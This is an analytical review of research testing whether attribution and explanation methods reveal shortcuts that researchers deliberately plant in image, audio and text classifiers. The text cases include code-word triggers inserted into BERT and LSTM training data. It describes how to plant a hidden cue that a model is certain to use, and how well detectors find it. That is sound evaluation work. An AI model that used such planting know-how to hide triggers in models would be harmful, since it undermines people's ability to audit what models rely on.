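Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes two networks that first trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet and finished on the same 250 experimental patterns. In between, one of them also trained on simulated patterns. The two were similarly accurate in ordinary tests, but attention maps and robustness tests distinguished them. The network without simulated training had learned to use background texture and pixel noise, while the other concentrated on the Bragg reflections.

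The simulated patterns probably helped because the researchers controlled what went into them. In 250 real measurements, the noise could easily vary with the composition of the sample, for example if the researchers measured similar samples on the same day. There is no reason to expect this in simulated patterns. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already generated patterns for the same alloy with a physical simulator in an earlier paper, *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

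The robustness tests are an important part of this evidence because a map that highlights the background shows that the network uses something there, but not whether it is texture, noise or a faint reflection that people would overlook.

### What a map cannot show

A map can also highlight the right place for the wrong reason. For example, the glaucoma model of Sourget and colleagues responded to the size of the optic disc. Such a model would score well on every measure in this section that compares a map with a marked region. Detecting the problem requires changing the property itself, here the size of the disc, while keeping its location the same.

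Noise causes the opposite difficulty because it has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. Suppose noise across a whole image adds 0.40 to a model's output and a lesion that covers 10 of the 196 patches adds 0.20. If the attribution for noise is spread evenly, every patch gets about 0.002 from noise, and each lesion patch gets another 0.02 from the lesion. The lesion is then about eleven times as bright as the rest of the heatmap, although the noise contributed twice as much to the output. The attribution share is more informative, since only 37% of the total lies inside the lesion, but it doesn't identify noise as the source of the rest. Someone who already suspects noise can test for it with TCAV, or add noise to the images and see whether the predictions change, but the heatmap was supposed to reveal the features a model uses without the need to suspect them first.

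## Do explanation methods find a shortcut that was planted?

A heatmap from a real model is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which features the model relies on. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models with a planted shortcut. They know where the shortcut is and which class it marks, so they can measure whether the explanation highlights it. They also have to prove that the model relies on the shortcut, because if it doesn't, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the shortcut is correct.

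### Forcing a model to use the cue

An earlier benchmark gave dogs and birds backgrounds that always matched the animal, on the assumption that a correct attribution map would highlight only the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained on the same data was accurate when shown only the animal, only the background or both. A map that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct.

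Their own method makes every feature except the planted cue less useful. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant the cue to match the new labels. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the cue is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5 that limit is 50%, so a model that does much better must be using the cue. A model that ignored the cue would get at least 60% of 200 test images right by luck only about 0.3% of the time.

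Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way to tell similar bird species apart. In one class they planted blur, noise, a watermark, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map should have put nearly all its attribution in the altered area, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. It was better at finding conspicuous watermarks, which people can see without help, than faint ones.

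Attribution maps often highlighted a watermark when it was present, but not the empty space where it would have been when it was missing. A model can predict the other class from the watermark's absence, so Zhou and colleagues count attribution to the empty space as correct.

When r = 0.5, the model has no real task to learn. When r is higher, the original features also carry information, and the correct attribution is less obvious. If a model is perfectly accurate, using Shapley values to split its accuracy between the cue and the original features gives the cue a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r is 0.8. As r rose, the share SHAP gave the cue fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other cues.

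Attention weights, which some text models use to decide how much each word contributes, did worse. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The model was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

The researchers recommend a "dry run" before examining a real model. Developers would train models that have to use a known cue and check that their chosen explanation method highlights it.

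### Tags, lines and occlusions in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested six explanation methods on classifiers trained to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. They planted one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the equipment can cause, or a slanting occlusion across the bottom of the image. The cue appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images and in none of the negative ones. Each test set had the same bias as its training set.

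They trained two classifiers, a standard ResNet-50 and Attri-Net, on each version. Attri-Net has an explanation built into its design. For each disease, it first generates a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of that disease, then feeds this map to a simple linear classifier.

For both classifiers and all three cues, AUC rose with the share of positives that had the cue and came close to 1 when every positive had it. The AUC formula for a model that detects only the cue gives 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00 at the four levels above zero. A model could therefore score higher on the biased test sets by using the shortcut. The rise is also fairly good evidence that the classifiers used the cues, because a classifier that ignored a cue would have scored about the same at every level.

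### Two measures of whether a map finds the cue

The first measure is confounder sensitivity:

confounder sensitivity = cue pixels among the top 10% of attributed pixels / all cue pixels

Suppose an X-ray has 10,000 pixels and the tag covers 200 of them. The top 10% is the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution. If 150 of the tag's pixels are among these, the confounder sensitivity is 150 / 200, or 0.75. A random map would score about 0.10.

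The other 850 top pixels can be anywhere without affecting the score. Sun and colleagues chose this deliberately because a model may use the heart as well as the tag. But a map can then score 1 even if the tag is hard to pick out among other bright areas. The maximum score is also lower for large cues. If an occlusion covered 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels, even a perfect map could score only 0.5.

This score also assumes that the model uses the whole cue. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports that models trained on skin images with a planted black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, mainly picked up the circle's border. A faithful map of such a model would leave most of the cue's pixels unhighlighted and get a low score.

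The second measure is the normalised cross-correlation between an image's maps with and without the cue. It is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a map gives the heart, lungs, shoulders and lower left corner the values 6, 2, 1 and 1. If adding a tag changes them to 2, 1, 1 and 6, the correlation is −0.24. If it changes them to 6, 2, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.98. When a cue flips the prediction, a good explanation should change too, so a low value is better.

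Neither measure is enough alone. A method that produces a different random map each time would have a seemingly excellent correlation near zero, but a confounder sensitivity of only 0.10. This matters for methods such as LIME, whose maps vary from run to run.

### How the six methods ranked

| Method | Classifier it explained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | Itself | Best balance across the cues |
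| SHAP | ResNet-50 | Very good on tags, weak on lines |
| LIME | ResNet-50 | Further from the ideal than SHAP |
| Gifsplanation | ResNet-50 | Further from the ideal than SHAP |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | Poor |
| Guided backpropagation | ResNet-50 | Poor, with similar sensitivity whether or not training included the cue |

(Gifsplanation edits an image to strengthen or weaken the prediction and maps what changed.)

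Sun and colleagues attribute SHAP's uneven results to the regions it works with. A small tag is likely to fit inside one region, but a line crosses many and fills only a little of each. For example, if the 10,000-pixel image is divided into 25 square blocks of 400 pixels, the top 10% of pixels covers two and a half blocks. A tag inside a single block can score 1, but a line from top to bottom crosses five blocks, so about half of it will fall outside the top 10% even if SHAP ranks all five blocks highest. Smaller blocks would help but require more computation.

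In the examples with lines, only Attri-Net's maps showed the cue in a form that people could recognise. Its first place is hard to interpret because it explained a different classifier from the other five methods, so the ranking of those five is a fairer comparison. If Attri-Net relied more on the lines than ResNet-50 did, its maps should have highlighted them more. The researchers suggest that the two classifiers may have made decisions differently, since SHAP tended to highlight only the cue while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart.

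They conclude that both SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify when a classifier relies on a shortcut. That seems too strong for SHAP, given its results on lines. The evidence better supports their more modest advice to prefer SHAP among the post-hoc methods tested.

### Only images where the prediction flips

Both measures use only images whose predicted class changes when the researchers add or remove the cue. This is a sensible way to prove reliance in individual images, but it excludes images where the cue changes the predicted probability without changing the class. For example, an image doesn't count if a tag raises the probability of disease from 0.60 to 0.90, although a doctor might well act differently on the two numbers.

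The rule is a bigger problem at 0% contamination, where confounder sensitivity should ideally be zero because the model had no reason to learn the cue. The rule counts only images in which adding the cue still flipped the prediction, perhaps because the model's score was already close to the threshold. The cue did influence the model in these images, so a map that highlights it isn't necessarily wrong. This weakens the comparison between guided backpropagation's scores with and without contamination, although their similarity is still a bad sign.

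Some results are missing at 100% contamination because no image met the rule. This is surprising, since predictions should be easiest to flip when a model has a near-perfect AUC and every positive image has the cue. The threshold may be the reason, because a model can have a perfect AUC while all its probabilities lie on the same side of the threshold. The missing results are from the setting where reliance on the cue was probably strongest. Ranking images by how much the cue changes the probability would avoid the problem.

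Sun and colleagues also used at most 100 images per test, to save computing time. This matters less because, if sensitivity varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 images would have a standard error of 0.03, precise enough to separate a good method from a poor one. A test with far fewer flipped images would be less precise.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses conflicting cases instead. The researchers pasted a coloured square into a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a new network at each level. Accuracy fell on the conflicting cases, which were ships with the square and dogs without it, so the network had learned the shortcut. Their explanation method highlights parts of the training images that influenced a prediction, so it can point to the source of the shortcut. As more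 of the dog pictures contained the square, a larger share of the attribution fell on it. They explained only five test pictures at each level, so this trend is less certain than the change in accuracy.

### Did guided training remove the tag?

Researchers can also use the built-in map to change what Attri-Net learns. In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in half of the CheXpert images that showed an enlarged heart. They examined the model's global explanation, which summarises a whole class instead of one patient. Its main part is the class centre, a typical attribution map that the model learns during training.

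The text was clearly legible in the class centre for an enlarged heart, and its confounder sensitivity was 0.747. It was also faintly visible in the centre for edema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not planted it for that disease. They think this is because the two conditions are correlated. If so, a shortcut planted for one disease can affect the diagnosis of another.

They then retrained the model with a penalty for attribution outside the middle of the image:

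guidance loss = 1 − (attribution inside the allowed area / total attribution)

If 30% of the attribution falls outside the area, the loss is 0.30. After this training, the class centre no longer showed the text, and the confounder sensitivity was 0.002.

That is a weak test of the repair, because the training directly penalised what the test measures. The low number shows that the penalty worked on the map. The researchers argue that the map is faithful because the final prediction comes from a linear classifier that uses only a coarse version of it. But the network that produces the map takes the whole X-ray as input, so it could detect the tag in the corner and respond by marking stronger signs of disease over the heart. The map would then look sound while the prediction still depended on the tag.

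Test scores could have settled this, but Sun and colleagues do not report the retrained model's AUC on clean images. They do report that guidance lowered AUC from 0.873 to 0.848 for models trained on ordinary CheXpert images. That drop is a rough measure of how much guidance reduces performance, but it is not evidence about the planted tag. Testing the retrained model on clean images would have shown whether it had learned to recognise an enlarged heart, and adding the tag to healthy patients' X-rays would have shown whether the tag still raised the model's score.

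*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* planted a cue in one class, trained a ResNet-50 and tried several repairs. It then measured accuracy on clean images and on images from every class with the cue added. The table shows the results for one repair, which suppresses the cue's direction in the network's activations when an image appears to contain the cue. The last column gives the TCAV score's distance from 0.5, where a distance of 0 means no consistent sensitivity to the cue.

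| Images and planted cue | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, cue in every class | Attribution on the cue | TCAV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 0.87 | 0.60 | 42% | 0.07 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.92 | 19% | 0.11 |
| Chest X-rays, brighter image | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.30 |

For skin lesions, the circle still lowered the repaired model's accuracy by 27 points and received much of the attribution. The timestamp lowered accuracy by only 5 points and received less attribution. TCAV misleadingly ranked the skin model as the least sensitive of the three, which is possible because TCAV scores ignore the size of an effect. Someone who checked the skin model only with TCAV could have concluded that the repair had worked.

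### Word order as a shortcut

It is easier to plant a cue that is certain to matter in text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added code words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single code word indicated the label. In the second, it indicated the label only if another particular word was also present. In the third, the order of two code words determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), two members of the team, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which belongs to class 0 because "zeroa" comes first and would belong to class 1 if the order were reversed.

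1. Copy some of the training examples, insert the code words at random positions and set the label by the rule. The enlarged training set is 20% bigger than the original.
2. For the rules that need two words, put a single code word into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that one word alone means nothing.
3. Train one model on the enlarged set and another on the original.
4. Test both on new examples that all contain the shortcut. The first model should score close to 100% and the second close to 50%.
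5. Rank the words in each example by attribution and count how many of the code words are at the top.

Step 4 proves that the first model relies on the shortcut. The second model scores 50%, so what it learned about the text did not help it predict these labels, and the first model's success must come from the code words. In the experiments, every model trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and those trained without one scored 50%. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points, so the models had also learned the real task.

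Step 5 measures precision. If the rule uses two code words and the two top-ranked words are "zeroa" and "charming", precision is 0.5 because only "zeroa" is a code word. The table gives the average for short film reviews. An LSTM is an older type of network than BERT and processes text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
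| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word's gradient is also a list, which researchers have to reduce to one number. Averaging the list lets positive and negative values cancel. For example, the gradient (3, −3) has an average of 0 but a length of 4.2. Bastings and colleagues think averaging is why another team found single-word shortcuts in only 12% to 13% of cases.

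Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and its results depend heavily on the choice of neutral input. For BERT on the word-order shortcut, precision was 0.71 with mask tokens as the neutral input and 0.31 with zeros. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference.

No method was best for both models, and methods that found single-word shortcuts did not always find two-word ones. For the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word shortcut, but its precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when the shortcut required a second word alongside the code word. Each result comes from one trained model, so small differences mean little, but a change from 1.00 to 0.51 between BERT and the LSTM is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to newer language models, and developers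 would do better to repeat the procedure on the type of model they are using.

A map that highlights "zeroa" and "onea" with perfect precision shows that both words matter, but not that the rule depends on their order.

### Cues that have no location

Confounder sensitivity and precision both need a cue whose location is marked, so neither works for noise across a whole image. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) instead measure whether explanations from models with a shortcut differ from those of models without one. Achara and colleagues also compare maps from several models to study cues that people cannot see, but they test one model at a time.

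Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models with a planted cue and 100 without it. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a second classifier to recognise whether a model had learned the shortcut, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows results for pictures of simple shapes.

| Type of explanation | Small square | Vertical stripe | Noise |
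|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Most influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Concepts found in the network | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Heatmaps therefore contain some information about noise, even though they cannot highlight it. The researchers say that people often can't see this information. The second classifier could find it because it had many labelled examples from models with and without the shortcut. Someone with a single model and no list of suspected shortcuts has no such examples, so these scores measure what an explanation contains, not what a user would learn from it.

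### Pairing test scores with explanations

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use test scores to decide whether a model has learned a shortcut, then check whether an explanation can identify it. They use real recordings in which two sounds occur together. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In each biased dataset, every clip of one target sound also contained a companion sound, and no other clip did. For example, laughter accompanied applause. In the matching clean dataset, no clip contained the companion sound.

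They tested each classifier trained on biased data on both kinds of test set. They counted the shortcut as learned only if the classifier scored significantly better on the biased set (p < 0.05). The score was the average of two recalls, one for the target sound and one for all the other sounds together.

To explain the classifier's output, they divided each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, hid different combinations of segments and measured how the output changed. They then silenced all but the most important 10% of each clip and asked six audio-language models to describe what remained. For each audio model, a text model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five concepts. A concept counted if it came from at least three of the six audio models.

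The table shows how much better each classifier did on the biased test set than on the clean one. The last column gives the concept closest to the companion sound.

| Target and companion | Gain, trained on biased data | Gain, trained on clean data | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | "Male speech" |
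| Liquid, female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | None |

The first four classifiers met the researchers' rule for having learned the shortcut, and the explanations for three of them clearly named it. The dog classifier showed no sign of using clocks (p = 0.433), and its explanation did not mention them.

This is a stronger test than checking whether a map highlights a planted cue, because the explanation can fail either by missing a shortcut that the model learned or by naming one that the model didn't learn. If researchers had assumed that the model learned every planted cue, they would have counted the dog result as a miss. The test scores also don't depend on the explanation method, so the check isn't circular the way the guided Attri-Net result was.

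The difference between a classifier's scores on the biased and clean test sets is an imperfect measure of shortcut learning, because the sets contain different clips of the target sound and one set may be easier. The classifiers trained on clean data give an idea of how much this matters. The bird classifier trained without wind still scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, nearly half the gain of the one trained with wind. For applause, the clips with laughter were harder, so the raw gain of 0.075 probably understates the shortcut. A better measure would be the gain of the classifier trained on biased data minus the gain of the one trained on clean data, which is 0.173 for applause, 0.093 for birds and 0.029 for dogs. With only about 50 test clips of each sound, a weak shortcut could also fail to reach significance and be counted as not learned.

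The attribution method may not be the reason wind wasn't named. One of the six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified wind, but the rule required three. A person listening to the selected clips might have recognised it too. Some of the successes may have been too easy. If people laughed while others clapped, any segment the classifier used to detect applause would also contain laughter, and the audio models would mention it. A useful control would be to run the explanation on the same laughter clips with the classifier trained on clean data. The dog result is somewhat reassuring because those clips contained clocks, but a quiet clock is easier to overlook than laughter.

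The explanations also included concepts that nobody had planted, such as "crowd noise" and "beep" for the applause classifier trained on clean data. Of the 30 clips behind these concepts, 21 had labels related to crowds and 15 had labels related to music, which can sound like a beep when cut short. Bolaños and colleagues consider it a strength that the method can discover unexpected shortcuts. But they had no test set without crowds or music, so they could not check whether the classifier relied on either. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines this harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for.

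## Do explanations reveal a shortcut nobody was looking for?

In most tests with planted cues, the person judging the explanation already knows where the cue is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanation methods would reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. Its starting example is an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but the engineer doesn't know this and has no version without the shortcut for comparison.

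### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and identifying ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, this cue marked the pre-puberty class.

To check what a model had learned, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the marked class. They then added the cue and counted how many images changed class:

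spurious score = images that moved to the marked class / all images tested

If 180 of 200 images moved, the score would be 0.90. A model counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The results therefore compare two extremes, and many real models probably fall between them, as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues seems to.

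The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare attribution maps. SSIM measures how alike two pictures look within small windows, and identical pictures score 1. The researchers counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image.

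| What the measure compares | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: reliant model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue: reliant model on untagged images, with normal model on the same images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, with reliant model on the same images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
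| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the known tag fairly well, but they also highlighted it in normal models, whose predictions it hardly ever changed. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag better in normal models (0.76) than in models that relied on it (0.71), so a user who saw the tag highlighted there could not have told whether the model relied on it.

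The raw values are hard to interpret because SSIM scores a window as a perfect match if both pictures are blank there. A small tag leaves most of the ideal map blank, so any map with only a few bright spots gets a good score. Cardozo and colleagues computed the known-cue measure for artificial heatmaps, and pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explanation. Comparing normal and reliant models is therefore more informative than judging whether 0.65 is high.

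Every method failed on blur. Even when the researchers knew about it, the known-cue values were only 0.13 to 0.21 for hand X-rays and at most 0.35 in any task. SSIM makes this failure look worse than it is, because a blurred background fills much of the image and a sparse map cannot match it. An appendix table also gives much higher values for blur in hand X-rays (0.49 to 0.92) under a label that seems to describe the same comparison, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. But Zhou and colleagues also found that maps work better for conspicuous marks than for faint ones.

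### Does a changed map amount to a warning?

The unknown-cue measure is meant for the engineer's situation, in which none of the available images shows the tag. A high value means the reliant model's maps look like a normal model's, so nothing would alert the engineer. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But three of the four values for hand X-rays lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which the paper itself treats as weak similarity. The reliant model's maps therefore differed a good deal from a normal model's, even on images without a tag.

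Their conclusion is still reasonable, but this measure is not the best argument for it. The engineer has only one model's maps and can't see how they differ from a normal model's. Two normal networks with different random starting points may also produce quite different maps. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, and comparing the normal ones with each other would show how much of the change is ordinary variation. Without that baseline, a value of 0.37 could mean that the shortcut altered the maps or that gradient maps vary a lot anyway.

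A changed map would be a warning only if it looked wrong by itself, for example by ignoring the bones. SSIM doesn't measure whether a map looks wrong.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures a model's sensitivity to a named concept. When they supplied the shortcuts as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between models that relied on a shortcut and normal models.

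Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. For a tagged test image, the reliant model's most influential training images more often carried the tag. But to find the shortcut this way, a user has to choose a tagged image and notice what the influential images have in common. A standard quality score for this method, the share of influential images from the test image's own class, rose in reliant models, so a user who trusted it would have rated the faulty model more highly.

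Software can propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, so the user would not have to guess them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur. Bolaños and colleagues' method names recurring sounds, but a person still has to decide which are suspicious.

### Maps that follow whatever stands out

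In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms with a larger experiment. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They tested every network on all three kinds of data.

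| Watermark in training | AUC, biased test | AUC, balanced test | AUC, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUCs clearly showed which networks had learned the shortcut, but the attribution maps barely did. For five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, the researchers divided the average attribution inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of the network's training data. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the training data was biased or balanced explained 2% to 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most attribution.

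One of the LRP versions used the same settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they found the copyright tag in horse photographs. Their map might therefore have highlighted the tag even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. Their finding is still convincing because editing the tag changed the predictions.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures stayed the same and the networks performed equally well, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. These methods evidently respond in part to the raw size of the pixel values. Other methods are affected by edges, which may also help explain the results on blur, since blurring a background removes its edges.

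"False alarm" is slightly inaccurate, because a map can correctly mark the watermark as important even when the network hasn't learned it as a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did a little worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark did affect their output. A network trained on balanced data may also need to detect the watermark to discount it. In both cases, a user looking for shortcuts would still draw the wrong conclusion from the map.

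The researchers also took absolute values, which discard the signs showing whether a region counted for or against a class. Some of the missing information could be in those signs.

### Sanity checks and guided backpropagation

Suspicion that some maps depend more on the image than on the model goes back to Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They proposed two tests that need no planted cue:

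1. Replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compute the map again at each stage. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on what the network learned.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised them. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, they do not depend on the link between images and labels.

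Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that uses no model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still recognisable in its maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels by signed attribution stopped resembling the original almost immediately. A person looking at such a map could easily mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

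Later work cast doubt on the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on these images, because their maps picked out the relevant object and looked different for a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's activity almost unchanged, so a method with little noise should still produce part of the same map. A noisier method can score better because its maps vary more. Failing the first test is therefore a reason to doubt a method but doesn't prove it useless.

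These results help to explain why guided backpropagation was the best of four methods at finding a known tag, at 0.81, but did badly in the tests by Sun and colleagues. A method that traces every sharp edge will highlight a tag whether or not the model uses it. It therefore does well when researchers test only models that rely on the tag, but poorly when they also test models that had no reason to use it, as Sun and colleagues did. The same weakness appears in the table for hand X-rays, where guided backpropagation also had the highest false-alarm values (0.68 and 0.61).

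False alarms may not be the whole explanation. Guided backpropagation's match with the ideal map rose by 0.20 from normal to reliant models, about as much as for integrated gradients (0.21) and more than for the plain gradient (0.09), so it did respond to reliance on the tag, at least by this measure. The two studies also scored maps differently, and SSIM favours the clean, sparse maps that guided backpropagation tends to produce. In practice, a user with a single model could not notice a rise of 0.20, because they have no normal version to compare it with.

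### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo and colleagues answered the 2022 study with the subtitle "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". Their Explainer Divergence Score is the accuracy of the second classifier that they trained to recognise a shortcut from a model's explanations. The idea comes from information theory. If both kinds of model are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is:

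lowest loss = 1 − D

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of model. It is 0 if the two sets of explanations follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers often have a loss well above the minimum, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

Unlike SSIM, accuracy has a clear baseline of 0.5 and works for any type of explanation. In a simulation with artificial heatmaps, perfect heatmaps scored 0.82 and pure noise scored 0.51.

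The researchers also repeated their experiment on simple flat shapes with pictures of three-dimensional ones:

| Type of explanation | Small square | Vertical stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Most influential training images | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts found in the network | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On flat shapes, influential training images had been the best method for all three cues, so the ranking of methods depends on the pictures used. More surprisingly, the heatmaps revealed the shortcut even in pictures that did not contain the cue and belonged to a class the cue had never marked. The second classifier was right on at least 98% of these.

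Attribution to the cue can't explain this, because the picture contained no cue. By the researchers' definition, a perfect heatmap of such a picture would look the same for both kinds of model, and in their simulation it scored 0.49. The second classifier must have used some side effect of the training. For example, a network that can rely on a square may learn the shapes less thoroughly, which could change its maps everywhere. Such a side effect could still help detect that a model uses a shortcut, but it would not identify the shortcut.

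The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues measured weak similarity on untagged images, which fits the finding that a shortcut changes the maps. But the second classifier learned to recognise that change from other models with the same shortcut. To show that heatmaps reveal an unknown shortcut, researchers would need to train the second classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes, for instance, and test it on models that rely on noise.

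### What people make of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

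| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group using TCAV conclusively rejected the model that relied on the shortcut, and only with a warning. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know what to look for.

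The results in the table are slightly more favorable to the explanations than that. People who had no warning but saw an explanation gave the reliant model a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. Those who saw influential training images were probably just more cautious in general, because they also gave the normal model a 3. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4, so they seem to have got some information from the explanations. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is only unsure about a model may well still use it.

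In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found a firmer response to a more obvious shortcut. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network that was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone. The attribution maps emphasised the background. In a separate study, 54 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The median ratings for the model with a spurious cue were 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the normal model.

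Most participants noticed that the spurious model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see wrong predictions. That clue is missing when a shortcut gives the right answer on the images being checked.

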